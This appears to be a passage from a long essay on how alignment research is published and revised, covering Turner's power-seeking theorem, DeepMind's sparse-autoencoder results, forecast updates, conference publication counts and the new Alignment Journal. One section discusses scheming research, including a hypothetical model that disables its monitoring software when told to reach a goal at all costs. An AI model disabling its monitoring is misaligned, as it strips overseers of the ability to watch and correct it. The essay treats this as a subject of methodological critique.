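An agent stuck with the candy can expect an average reward of 1/2, while one that waits can expect 2/3. Turner's measure of power is based on this average, so waiting gives the agent more power. If the agent cares enough about the future, waiting is also the best choice for two-thirds of reward functions, because it leads to two of the three possible endings. If the candy stood for being switched off and waiting led to 1,000 other endings, only one reward function in 1,001 would favour being switched off. The paper's theorem extends this to many more environments and doesn't require independent rewards.

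On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of the post, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". By then he thought it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward does, and he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed his later post on the subject. Developers use reward to adjust a network during training, but the trained network needn't have reward as its goal or choose the best actions for obtaining it. Counting the reward functions that favour survival therefore shows little about what a real trained system will do.

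That note is about the post, but Turner wrote in another forum post that the paper itself makes the same mistake "super strongly". He was still proud of the paper and thought it well written within its scope, and he said he had since added disclaimers to it.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" appears in the NeurIPS proceedings with its original abstract and no correction notice. That abstract still refers to agents seeking power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them". On arXiv, where Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) first posted the paper, the abstract of a later version says "their objectives" instead. The change removes the suggestion that a trained agent adopts whatever goal its developers choose.

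NeurIPS published a correction of sorts as another paper. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) wrote in their abstract that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and that the real world is not fully observable, although the earlier theorem had assumed it was. They then proved a broader result that applies to many imperfect decision-making methods, which gave them a new theorem to submit. Turner's 2023 note contains no new theorem, and it is hard to see which conference track would have accepted it.

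Forum readers had objected much earlier. In 2021 one complained that the paper never said in simple terms which environments its main claim covered, and that the title could give the impression that it had proved a core argument for AI risk. The paper did warn in its conclusion that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Academic criticism included Thorstad's working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which examined how far such theorems bear on the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk.

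Another reader found a technical weakness in the follow-up paper, which compares options by asking which one does better for most goals. Imagine three options with these scores on three goals:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

"Better for most goals" doesn't always give a ranking, because A can beat B on two goals out of three, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two. The reader proposed a definition that avoids this and thought the main power-seeking results would still hold. Turner agreed with the parts he could check in about ten minutes and encouraged the reader to write a full post. This comment went deeper than many conference reviews do, though Shah may be right that such comments are rare.

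### DeepMind's negative results

Turner changed his mind about finished work, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, used a forum post in March 2025 to explain why it was changing its research plans. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand.

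The team tested whether these features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. It compared probes that used the features with ordinary probes trained directly on the network's activity. The important test was on kinds of prompts that hadn't appeared in training, because understandable features might have been expected to help most there. The ordinary probes were almost perfect on these prompts, and the probes restricted to a few features did clearly worse. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

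The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and work on other approaches, though it thought they could still help people explore a model or notice problems in a dataset. One detection task isn't enough to judge how useful the method is, particularly because ordinary probes work best when researchers already know what they are looking for. But the team had spent a long time on the method and had good reason to hope for a better result, which makes the negative finding more credible.

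A conference might have accepted the experiments, since many people had expected the method to work, but probably not the team's decision to move on. Other groups choosing a research topic would want to know about that decision because the team was experienced, and in a forum post the team can also explain how far its reasons went beyond this one test.

### Timelines that move both ways

The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones and revises them in dated posts. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In December 2025 the project released a new forecasting model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model did, mainly because the project now expected AI to speed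 up research less before that point.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts the other way, to earlier dates, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. They gave several reasons, including METR's new measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. They now thought this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, faster than they had assumed.

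Readers can check such an update more easily than a general statement that progress has been surprising. If METR's measurements turned out to be wrong, they would know which way to adjust the forecast. Carlsmith's 2022 note did not include this detail. But two large revisions in about four months show how sensitive the dates are to modelling choices, so the exact year is not a reliable basis for planning.

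### Is announcing an update just for show?

Forum readers admire people who change their minds, so authors can gain respect by announcing that they have changed theirs. They may exaggerate small changes, or admit to errors that do them no harm. Readers also see only the updates that authors choose to publish. Someone who announces three minor changes of mind and doesn't mention a major one will look more open than a colleague who announces none.

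One objection to public updates is that authors may publish them to look virtuous. The usual reply is that motives don't matter if the update is informative. This seems right when the author names the evidence and says what will change as a result. DeepMind's team published its comparison and redirected its own work. Turner told readers that one of his best-known results had little practical relevance, an admission that could hurt his reputation. The objection is stronger against an author who reports only having "updated a lot".

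Probabilities make it possible to test for exaggerated updates. Suppose someone starts with credence *p* in a claim and changes it several times before learning the answer. If they respond to evidence consistently, the squares of all the changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, should on average add up to

*p*(1 − *p*)

For a probability that starts at 30%, the expected total of squared changes is 0.21. A change of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the total, but a swing from 30% to 70% and back adds 0.32. One such swing could easily happen, but an author whose totals were well above the expected figure over many questions would probably be overreacting to news or playing to an audience. Totals well below it would suggest stubbornness. To apply this to the AI Futures Project, one would need its probabilities for fixed claims, such as an automated coder existing by the end of 2028,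 and would have to wait until those claims were settled.

### When the whole field may be mistaken

Individual updates help less when most researchers in an area share a mistake. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, raised this possibility in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which examines research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

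They found similar faults in some of the work on scheming, including weak or missing control conditions. Suppose researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and it then disables its monitoring software. Unless they also run the same test without that instruction, they can't tell whether the model had a hidden goal or was doing what the prompt seemed to require. Words like "scheming" can make it sound established that the model had a hidden goal.

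One answer is that a single example can still matter for safety. If a model disables its monitoring even once, its developers should want to know, whatever the explanation. But this only justifies reporting the event, not making a claim about the model's motives. The criticism also applies less to alignment studies with informative controls, such as the study of emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues.

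The ape research also produced a well-known published change of mind. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, hoping to show that an ape could form sentences, and at first he thought he had succeeded. When he studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made, and he reported this in *Science* in 1979. He could find the mistake because he had recorded whole sessions, not just the memorable moments. Alignment researchers can give their critics the same opportunity by publishing complete transcripts.

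## How much alignment research now appears at conferences, and which kinds do not?

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted nine papers on AI safety in 2019, and ICML and ICLR alone accepted 999 in 2026. These figures come from the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset described in the LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. Its creators had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three conferences since 2019, using only titles and abstracts. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

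| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, so the share of papers about safety is a better guide than the number. The tracker doesn't yet include NeurIPS 2026. If NeurIPS accepts about 5,300 papers, as it did last year, and 8.3% of them are about safety, the 2026 total will be around 1,400 safety papers.

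### A tiny base and a blurred boundary

The share of safety papers has grown 25-fold since 2019, but this figure depends on a count of just nine papers that year. If the model missed another nine, the share grew only 12.5-fold. The 2022 count of 48 papers is a safer baseline, and the share has grown almost ninefold since then.

The tracker also leaves out workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference. A safety workshop at ICLR in 2019 accepted 35 papers, nearly four times as many as the tracker found in all three main programmes. Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) counts only five of these as work on long-term safety or making AI share human values. Some of the growth since then may therefore be work that authors would once have sent to a workshop.

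The tracker's creators admit that the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy. They adjusted their instructions to the model until the results seemed fair to them, and they publish its reasoning for every paper. Their post doesn't give an error rate, but the model labelled only 0.3% of 2019 papers as safety, so it can't have wrongly included more than 0.3% that year. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes, far too few to explain the growth.

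A change in how authors write abstracts could explain more of it. Safety used to be a fringe subject in computer science departments and is now popular, so authors have more reason to mention it. The grokking paper, for example, said little about AI risk, and a model given only its abstract might not have classified it as safety research.

"Safety" is also a broader label than "alignment". About a third of the tracker's safety papers are about adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to mislead a model), red-teaming or safeguards, and some of these are closer to computer security. A separate count, *Whose Safety?* (2026), found 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, while the tracker has 1,320 for the same years. The difference is probably because *Whose Safety?* also covers language-processing and ethics venues and uses its own definition of safety. In both counts, interpretability,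 the study of how models work internally, has far more papers than any other subject.

### Who writes the new papers?

The tracker's creators also searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found at least one of these names in five of the nine papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The number of papers with no known tie to these groups rose from 4 to 804.

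Nine papers are also too few to give a reliable starting share here. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a tie. Excluding 2026, about 450 of 1,350 did, or a third, so the 2026 share was about half the earlier share.

The creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and they couldn't retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers. Even if all 45 had a tie to a listed organisation, the share for 2026 would be only about a fifth. The list is also fairly broad. It includes Google DeepMind, whose researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI (74), Anthropic (51) and MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors and led 48 papers. Open Philanthropy is by far the most common charitable funder, credited in 120 papers.

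Most of the growth therefore seems to come from people whom these organisations neither employ nor fund. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a broader set of articles, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of safety research. All three are also major centres of general AI research. But people with no ties to these organisations may still read the forum every day, so the figures can't show how many of them know its conventions.

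### What the conferences hardly publish

The language model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 |
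| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms | 5 |
| Biorisk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

The five largest subjects account for over 80% of the papers. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised goal-directed agents, makes up about 1%. Strategy and forecasting, which would include work like Carlsmith's report, has eight papers in eight years.

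Conferences plausibly publish less work on strategy and forecasting, which relies heavily on credences and cruxes, than other kinds of alignment research. According to *Whose Safety?*, 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and very few deal with the catastrophes that people cite when they argue publicly for safety research. No automated metric can establish whether 40% is a reasonable credence for an event before 2070, so a paper whose main evidence is a chain of such judgements contains little of what reviewers are used to assessing.

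The inference is weaker for agent foundations because researchers there often prove theorems, which reviewers can check without knowing how confident anyone is. Confidence matters mainly in judging whether the result applies to real systems, as with Turner's power-seeking theorem.

Some experimental subjects are just as rare. Nine papers are about control, the attempt to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. Both are fairly new as separate subjects, and the one-label rule may undercount them, since a control experiment that uses a second model to watch the first could be labeled as monitoring.

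The tracker covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers reject work on strategy or authors don't submit it. It also doesn't show how conference subjects compare with those on the forum, where strategy posts might be 5% of alignment writing or 40%. The tracker's creators suggest extending the analysis to LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts. Using the same instructions for papers and posts could show which subjects are rare only at conferences.

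Companies also keep some safety work from appearing anywhere. A former OpenAI researcher told the news site Transformer that the company held claims about AI's benefits to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that expecting trouble with approval affected which projects people took on. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they suggest that reviewers' preferences only partly explain why some work doesn't appear at conferences.

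### Why authors take their work to venues

In 2022, a forum author argued that many posts should be on arXiv, where people would find them through Google Scholar and could cite them more easily, and where a clear record would make it harder for someone else to claim the idea. One reader agreed, saying that when they summarised research for governments and companies, they almost always left out anything that scholarly databases didn't list. The author thought a conference paper would bring even more readers and citations but take significantly more work.

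David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia were missing out on help from strangers with useful expertise. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, he had asked them why they didn't publish in the usual venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. Krueger suggested that their funding should depend on producing work that outsiders could follow.

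Krueger also suspected that staying out of academic venues protected researchers from competition, since anyone interested in their area would have to come to them. Several readers found this unconvincing. Forum posts are free to read, and people may avoid academic writing simply because it is tedious. Tedium fits what the researchers told Krueger and doesn't require a hidden motive.

Papers matter most for people at the start of their careers, who may have no doctorate and little else to show an employer. One reader had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and took that as a bad sign, while others couldn't connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough to judge whether it was wrong. Such readers may not respond even to a good argument.

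Some authors also find that they think more clearly when they write for reviewers. One who regularly publishes both on forums and at conferences warned that authors can easily feel they are making progress on work that reviewers would quickly recognise as a duplicate or not fully thought out. Researchers in natural language processing have similarly complained that newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues.

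### The case for staying on the forum

Turning a post into a paper can take far longer than writing the post. One author logged 89 hours on the conversion, after probably spending less than 20 hours on the original. A co-author spent another 20 to 60 hours, bringing the conversion to between 109 and 149 hours, and the paper went only to arXiv, without peer review. The co-author thought that the extra text, figures and citations had improved the work, but that the more scholarly style had not.

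Review then adds months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center pointed out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend the time writing. How much these delays matter depends partly on when a researcher expects such systems, and someone who expects them in 2050 loses much less by waiting months for a decision.

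One alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience thought that aiming for a conference could cut some people's useful work by half or more, because it might change which problems they choose. He instead reached neuroscientists by writing posts without alignment jargon, asking scientists for comments before publishing, and emailing them questions about their papers. Some told him he might be the first person, apart from their collaborators and referees, to read a paper of theirs in detail. He believed he had already reached more neuroscientists this way than he would have by spending the same time on peer-reviewed papers.

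A critic replied that he was unusually energetic and that most people would not do all this. The critic also argued that publication is a public good. Most of its benefits go to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little.

That is a fair reason to doubt authors' own calculations, but it doesn't show that more of them should submit to conferences. A clear forum post also benefits other people, and so does the research an author could have done in those 100 hours. The case for a paper seems strongest when the work is already close to paper form, or when the people best able to check it don't read the forum. It is weaker for an early idea the author expects to abandon within a month.

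### arXiv's rule on position papers

Researchers can compromise by putting a paper on arXiv without submitting it to a conference, but the site's moderators reject some submissions. Nanda uploaded his grokking post as a PDF in 2022, and they rejected it. He then had it properly typeset, and they rejected it again without explanation, although one moderator reportedly liked the content. Other authors had no such trouble, and one with 28 papers on the site said that submitting usually took less than 15 minutes.

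In October 2025, arXiv made the compromise harder for some conceptual work. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), the computer science category now considers review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv said it would probably reject papers submitted without proof of this, and described the change mainly as stricter enforcement of old rules.

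arXiv's reason was that language models had made it quick and easy to write papers without new results. In the part of the statement that HKUST Library quotes, arXiv said that submissions had risen sharply across the site but especially in computer science. LessWrong's moderators responded to the same flood with labels for machine-written text, whereas arXiv relies on reviewers elsewhere to decide whether a position paper is worth reading.

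The rule doesn't cover papers that report new experiments or theorems, so most of the tracker's subjects should be largely unaffected. It matters more for a paper arguing, say, that current training methods will produce deceptive models, which the moderators could reasonably call a position paper. Experienced authors used to recommend arXiv's "Computers and Society" section for conceptual alignment work, but the rule applies there too because that section belongs to the computer science category.

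These papers now have to go through review before they can appear on arXiv. An author could submit to the position-paper tracks at ICML or NeurIPS, but would then wait months for a decision. Forecasts revised as often as the AI Futures Project's could be out of date before they reached arXiv.

Authors can still publish on the forum or on their own websites. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors affected by the rule to deposit their papers there and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes them easier to cite. Independent researchers may not have a university repository, and papers deposited in one won't appear in the arXiv listings that many machine-learning researchers follow. Nobody seems to have counted the alignment papers arXiv has rejected under the rule.

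### Close networks, shared jargon and newcomers

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., *First Monday*, 2024) is an ethnography of the community that many conference authors are now joining. It covers online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community" that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

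These activities support one another. A student might discover AI risk through a reading group, learn the vocabulary on a forum, then take a job at an AI company and read safety papers posted on the same forum. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's ideas with them. In his summary of the ethnography, Navaie highlights the community's close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Ahmed and colleagues saw a risk that members of such a community would think too much alike.

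Jargon such as "crux" and "credence" saves time among people who know it, but it can put off everyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 47% of whom said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea behind Turner's power-seeking theorem. The safety researchers knew these ideas but were less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts. They made up 9% of the sample, about ten people, so the finding about them is tentative.

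Forum readers can find academic prose just as hard to read. When someone posted the ethnography's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one commenter struggled with the long paragraphs and couldn't work out the main point.

Some evidence suggests that the community is less closed than its critics think. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers and measured how strongly authors favoured co-authors from their own kind of institution, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (they never work with anyone else). The result was 0.087, although Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were more inward-looking than universities and non-profits. But the study used papers that people in the field already considered important, and found many of them through LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It therefore shows that members work across institutions, but doesn't show whether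 they work with people outside the community. A reader of Transformer's article also objected that most MATS scholars do publish at a main conference, but gave no figures.

Newcomers could help the community notice mistakes that all its members share, because they haven't spent years with the same arguments and many know more about experimental methods. They may also have different interests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers in *AI Safety for Everyone*, using a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a familiar engineering problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that treating safety as mainly about existential risk can exclude researchers who want to make AI safe for other reasons.

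If more of these researchers join, the average safety paper may have better experiments and less discussion of catastrophe. It may also have fewer explicit credences, since people who learned to write for conferences have had little reason to state them. The point about credences is a guess, because nobody has compared the two groups' papers.

Conference norms can also narrow a field. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the editors of the *First Monday* issue that included the ethnography, who argued that a small group of industrialists limits what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. *Whose Safety?* suggests a different gap. Only about 1% of safety papers study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. Newcomers have so far added little work of these kinds.

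More papers don't necessarily mean more progress. One forum author, who used a language model to build a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers, had the impression that most had little substance and served mainly to advance academic careers. *You should go to ML conferences* is more positive. It guesses that conferences contain two to three times as much relevant work on current AI methods as the forum and similar channels, though with even more to sift through. The tracker's creators think that people trying to help the field should now focus on making existing researchers' work better and more relevant, rather than only on increasing the number of papers.

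## Can a peer-reviewed venue keep the forum's conventions?

In March 2026 a group of alignment researchers announced the Alignment Journal. It is meant for work that needs closer checking than a forum post gets but has little chance at a machine-learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. The group expected to start taking submissions in April at the earliest, and the journal opened to all authors in October. By October 22, its website listed four papers under review and none published. For now, the best evidence about the journal is its rules and a trial that some of the same people ran at a 2025 conference.

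### What the journal accepts

The journal's team set out its scope in the post *The Alignment Journal*, asking for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" can pass this test. Editors reject benchmark papers without review, along with interpretability results that describe a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would probably reject the invented probe study because it makes no such claim. They do want rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models, which might include work like the emergent misalignment experiments.

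A submission to the journal must be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The last requirement is stricter than TMLR's, which is only that some readers be interested. To count as correct, a paper must also give its caveats prominence in proportion to their seriousness, for instance by putting them in the abstract. NeurIPS encourages a limitations section, but a hurried reader may never reach it. Following the journal's rule would do much of what a good epistemic status note does.

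*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the four papers under review, suggests how this might look. It proves that a panel of AI reviewers voting on another AI's proposed actions can protect a user even if no reviewer shares the user's goals. Suppose the user cares equally about speed and accuracy, while one reviewer cares only about speed and another only about accuracy. If both honestly report that an action is an improvement, the user must gain too. The abstract states that when reviewers vote strategically, approving actions despite some objections can be unsafe, even if every reviewer is aligned.

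After the March announcement, a reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy. One of the founders replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, and that it could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. By October, the philosopher Seth Lazar had joined the senior editorial board, and the journal was inviting work that connects alignment with moral philosophy. But it is unlikely to review papers on governance or AI's effects on society, and it rejects position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A report like Carlsmith's, which relies partly on judgements about incentives and how society would respond, would probably be out of scope.

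The founders said in March that they didn't yet plan to publish replications of experiments, partly to keep the scope narrow. The journal does seek negative results, counterexamples and refutations of published claims. A researcher can therefore submit a disproof of a published theorem, but probably not a rerun of an experiment that gives the same result. Navaie's code would require such replications for claims about reducing catastrophic risk.

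Another of the four papers, a survey titled *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, examines the limitations of more than twenty proposed ways to control superintelligent AI. The journal normally requires authors to post a preprint before submitting, but it exempts types of paper that the appropriate archive doesn't allow, so arXiv's rule on review articles needn't prevent a submission.

### Caveats written by a reviewer

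Each paper accepted by the Alignment Journal will have two abstracts, the usual one by its authors and a reviewer abstract, which the website now calls a review summary. In *The Alignment Journal*, the post announcing that submissions were open, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) count these summaries among the journal's three main innovations. The other two are paying and naming reviewers, and using language models to help with the work. The founders complain that in ordinary peer review, experts spend hours on a paper, but readers learn only whether the venue accepted it.

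Under the founders' plan, the editor asks one reviewer to write roughly one to three paragraphs on the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who is likely to find it worth reading. The reviewer can draw on anything in the review discussion.

Like an epistemic status note, a reviewer abstract gives readers the caveats before they start. But the reviewer, unlike the author, may not know how many attempts failed or which step the author trusts least. The reviewer does have less reason to excuse the paper's faults and may know the related work better. A reviewer of the invented probe study could have pointed out the missing control but couldn't have reported the author's 30% credence.

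The organisers of the 2025 trial told reviewers to avoid overall verdicts. A reviewer was to describe a problem so that readers could judge it for themselves, rather than just call something weak. This avoids the vagueness of a note like "pretty confident", but readers don't learn how likely the reviewer thinks the main claim is to be true. The founders are generally wary of fine-grained scores because they think numbers such as an average rating would look more precise than peer review can be.

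Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract. They can ask for changes and, if the reviewers and editors refuse, withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes nothing. Forum authors can't stop critics from publishing. Roger, for example, didn't need Burns's permission to publish his experiments on the latent-knowledge method.

Authors have the right to withdraw, which gives them some leverage because withdrawing would waste everyone's work on the review. The editor is supposed to look for wording that both sides can accept, which may soften a fair criticism. Readers will never see the reviewer abstracts that authors found intolerable.

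The founders' tentative rules on confidentiality give reviewers another incentive to be mild. Reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous to them during review. The discussion is private because the founders think public review makes people less honest and more combative. If the journal accepts the paper, it names the reviewers by default. If it rejects the paper, the authors may publish the discussion, but the reviewers stay anonymous. A reviewer with serious doubts about a powerful colleague's paper may therefore find it safer to recommend rejection than to recommend acceptance and publish the doubts. Editors can grant permanent anonymity in unusual cases, which would help if reviewers felt able to ask for it.

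### Two examples from ODYSSEY

The trial took place at ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series, which focuses on mathematical approaches to alignment. For each accepted paper, one reviewer wrote a reviewer abstract.

Abram Demski's paper "Communication & Trust" is about updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski wanted to know when an agent using this theory would be content to keep using it if it could rewrite itself. He wrote in the abstract that earlier proofs were not entirely satisfying because they relied on strong assumptions, and that he was offering a new attempt. A reader could easily infer that his attempt didn't rely on strong assumptions.

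The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that Demski's theorems rely on strong assumptions. He explained that one theorem covers certain decision problems, in which an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which that trust would be justified. Herrmann thought the paper contributed more by clarifying concepts, such as what makes a decision problem fair, than by offering surprising mathematics.

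He also identified a modelling choice that matters to supporters of rival theories. Demski treats two copies of an agent, one seeing red and the other green, the same way as one agent that might see either. This suits updateless theories better than those in which an agent revises its plans after each observation. Demski had acknowledged this, but not in the abstract.

Shah had doubted that reviewers of alignment posts would discuss the details, but Herrmann's review did. The organisers chose this example to show the format at its best, so we can't infer from it how often reviewers do this.

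In the second example, "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence", Aryeh Brill used a mathematical model to study how an AI system of limited size should divide its capacity between circuits that each help with one task and circuits that take up more capacity but help with every task. Brill wrote in his abstract that general abilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale" and then become relatively less important as models grow.

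An alignment researcher might connect this with grokking, in which a network suddenly improves during training. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explained that nothing in Brill's model is learned. The model gives the best division of capacity for each system size, so the jump occurs between smaller and larger systems, not during the training of one system. Saurous added that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once, and that it was unclear which parameter values were realistic. A specialist could have inferred the first point from Brill's phrase "optimally instantiates", but many readers would have missed it.

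Saurous didn't mention in his abstract that general abilities become relatively less important after the threshold. Someone who read only that abstract would miss half of Brill's main result, so readers need both.

The organisers said they were very pleased with the reviewer abstracts and had seen little of the conflict with authors they had feared. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that readers benefited. One could test this by giving some readers Brill's abstract alone and others both abstracts, then asking both groups whether the sudden change happens during training. The journal has promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, but none of these measures what readers understood.

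### What the journal leaves out

The journal keeps the epistemic status note in altered form. It doesn't ask authors for credences or require them to name their cruxes, although readers can at least work out what would refute a claim if it is precise enough to be wrong.

Published updates fit less easily, because the journal treats the accepted version of an article as permanent. That leaves no obvious place for a note like the one Turner added to his forum post. Since the journal welcomes refutations, an author could submit a separate paper refuting their earlier one if they had enough to say. A good reviewer abstract might have prevented some of the confusion over Turner's theorem by stating its limits on the day of publication.

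### Will other academics trust paid reviewers?

Academic reviewers are usually unpaid. ODYSSEY's organisers offered to pay theirs, and the journal's founders proposed a more detailed payment scheme as a starting point.

| | ODYSSEY | Journal's proposed starting rates |
|---|---|---|
| Useful or standard review | $200 | $100 plus $20 per page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Twice the standard rate |
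| Early review | No bonus | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |

Under the proposed rates, someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted it two weeks early and wrote the reviewer abstract would earn

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

How much more a reviewer earns by choosing care over speed depends on the paper's length. For a ten-page paper, an excellent review adds $300 to the reviewer's pay, and so does submitting three weeks early. A reviewer who needed those three weeks to turn a standard review into an excellent one would therefore earn nothing extra by taking them. For a 20-page paper, they would earn $200 more.

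ODYSSEY provides little evidence on whether payment works. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply after the conference. The organisers thought this might be a reason to pay for the whole discussion, but they couldn't separate the effect of payment from the effect of the conference deadline. When they described the trial, they hadn't yet paid anyone or surveyed the participants.

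The founders acknowledged that paying reviewers might look odd or untrustworthy to other academics, as if researchers had found another way to pocket charitable money. Editors might also favour their friends when deciding which reviews were excellent, and reviewers might suspect that favourable reviews earned more. Some people, including many government employees, can't accept payment at all. The founders plan to let reviewers give the money to charity instead, though they recognise this is a weaker incentive.

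They mainly argue that good reviewing is worth the cost. They think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, which would add between 1.5% and 6% to the $50,000 to $200,000 it takes to produce a typical American research paper. They call the payments an experiment and say they will change or drop them if the payments do harm. This is a good argument for trying the scheme, but sceptical academics may worry less about the amount than about who receives it.

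That worry would be greater if all the reviewers were insiders, which the founders hope to avoid by recruiting from neighbouring fields. Editors will typically invite no more than one of the reviewers an author suggests. Anyone can volunteer to review a paper listed on the website, but the editor decides whether they have the expertise. By 22 October, the four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed.

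The senior editors include academics at MIT, Stanford and University College London as well as people who have long worked on alignment. Advisers don't normally handle papers, and an adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against editors. These arrangements should help, although people from different institutions may still share assumptions about AI risk.

The founders may also sound like insiders. One reader of the March announcement thought it was written for LessWrong, citing phrases such as "status-chasing bottleneck" and "counterfactually positive impact". A founder replied that the team just tended to talk that way and would try to use more conventional language.

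### The Unjournal's ratings

The Unjournal, which compiled the table of forum cruxes described earlier, separates evaluating research from publishing it. According to its slides, an economics paper may spend six months to ten years in review, after which readers learn only which journal accepted it. The Unjournal instead pays experts to evaluate work that is already public, and publishes their reports and ratings with the authors' response and a manager's summary. Authors can still submit the work to a journal at any time, whereas a paper in the Alignment journal can't appear in another journal.

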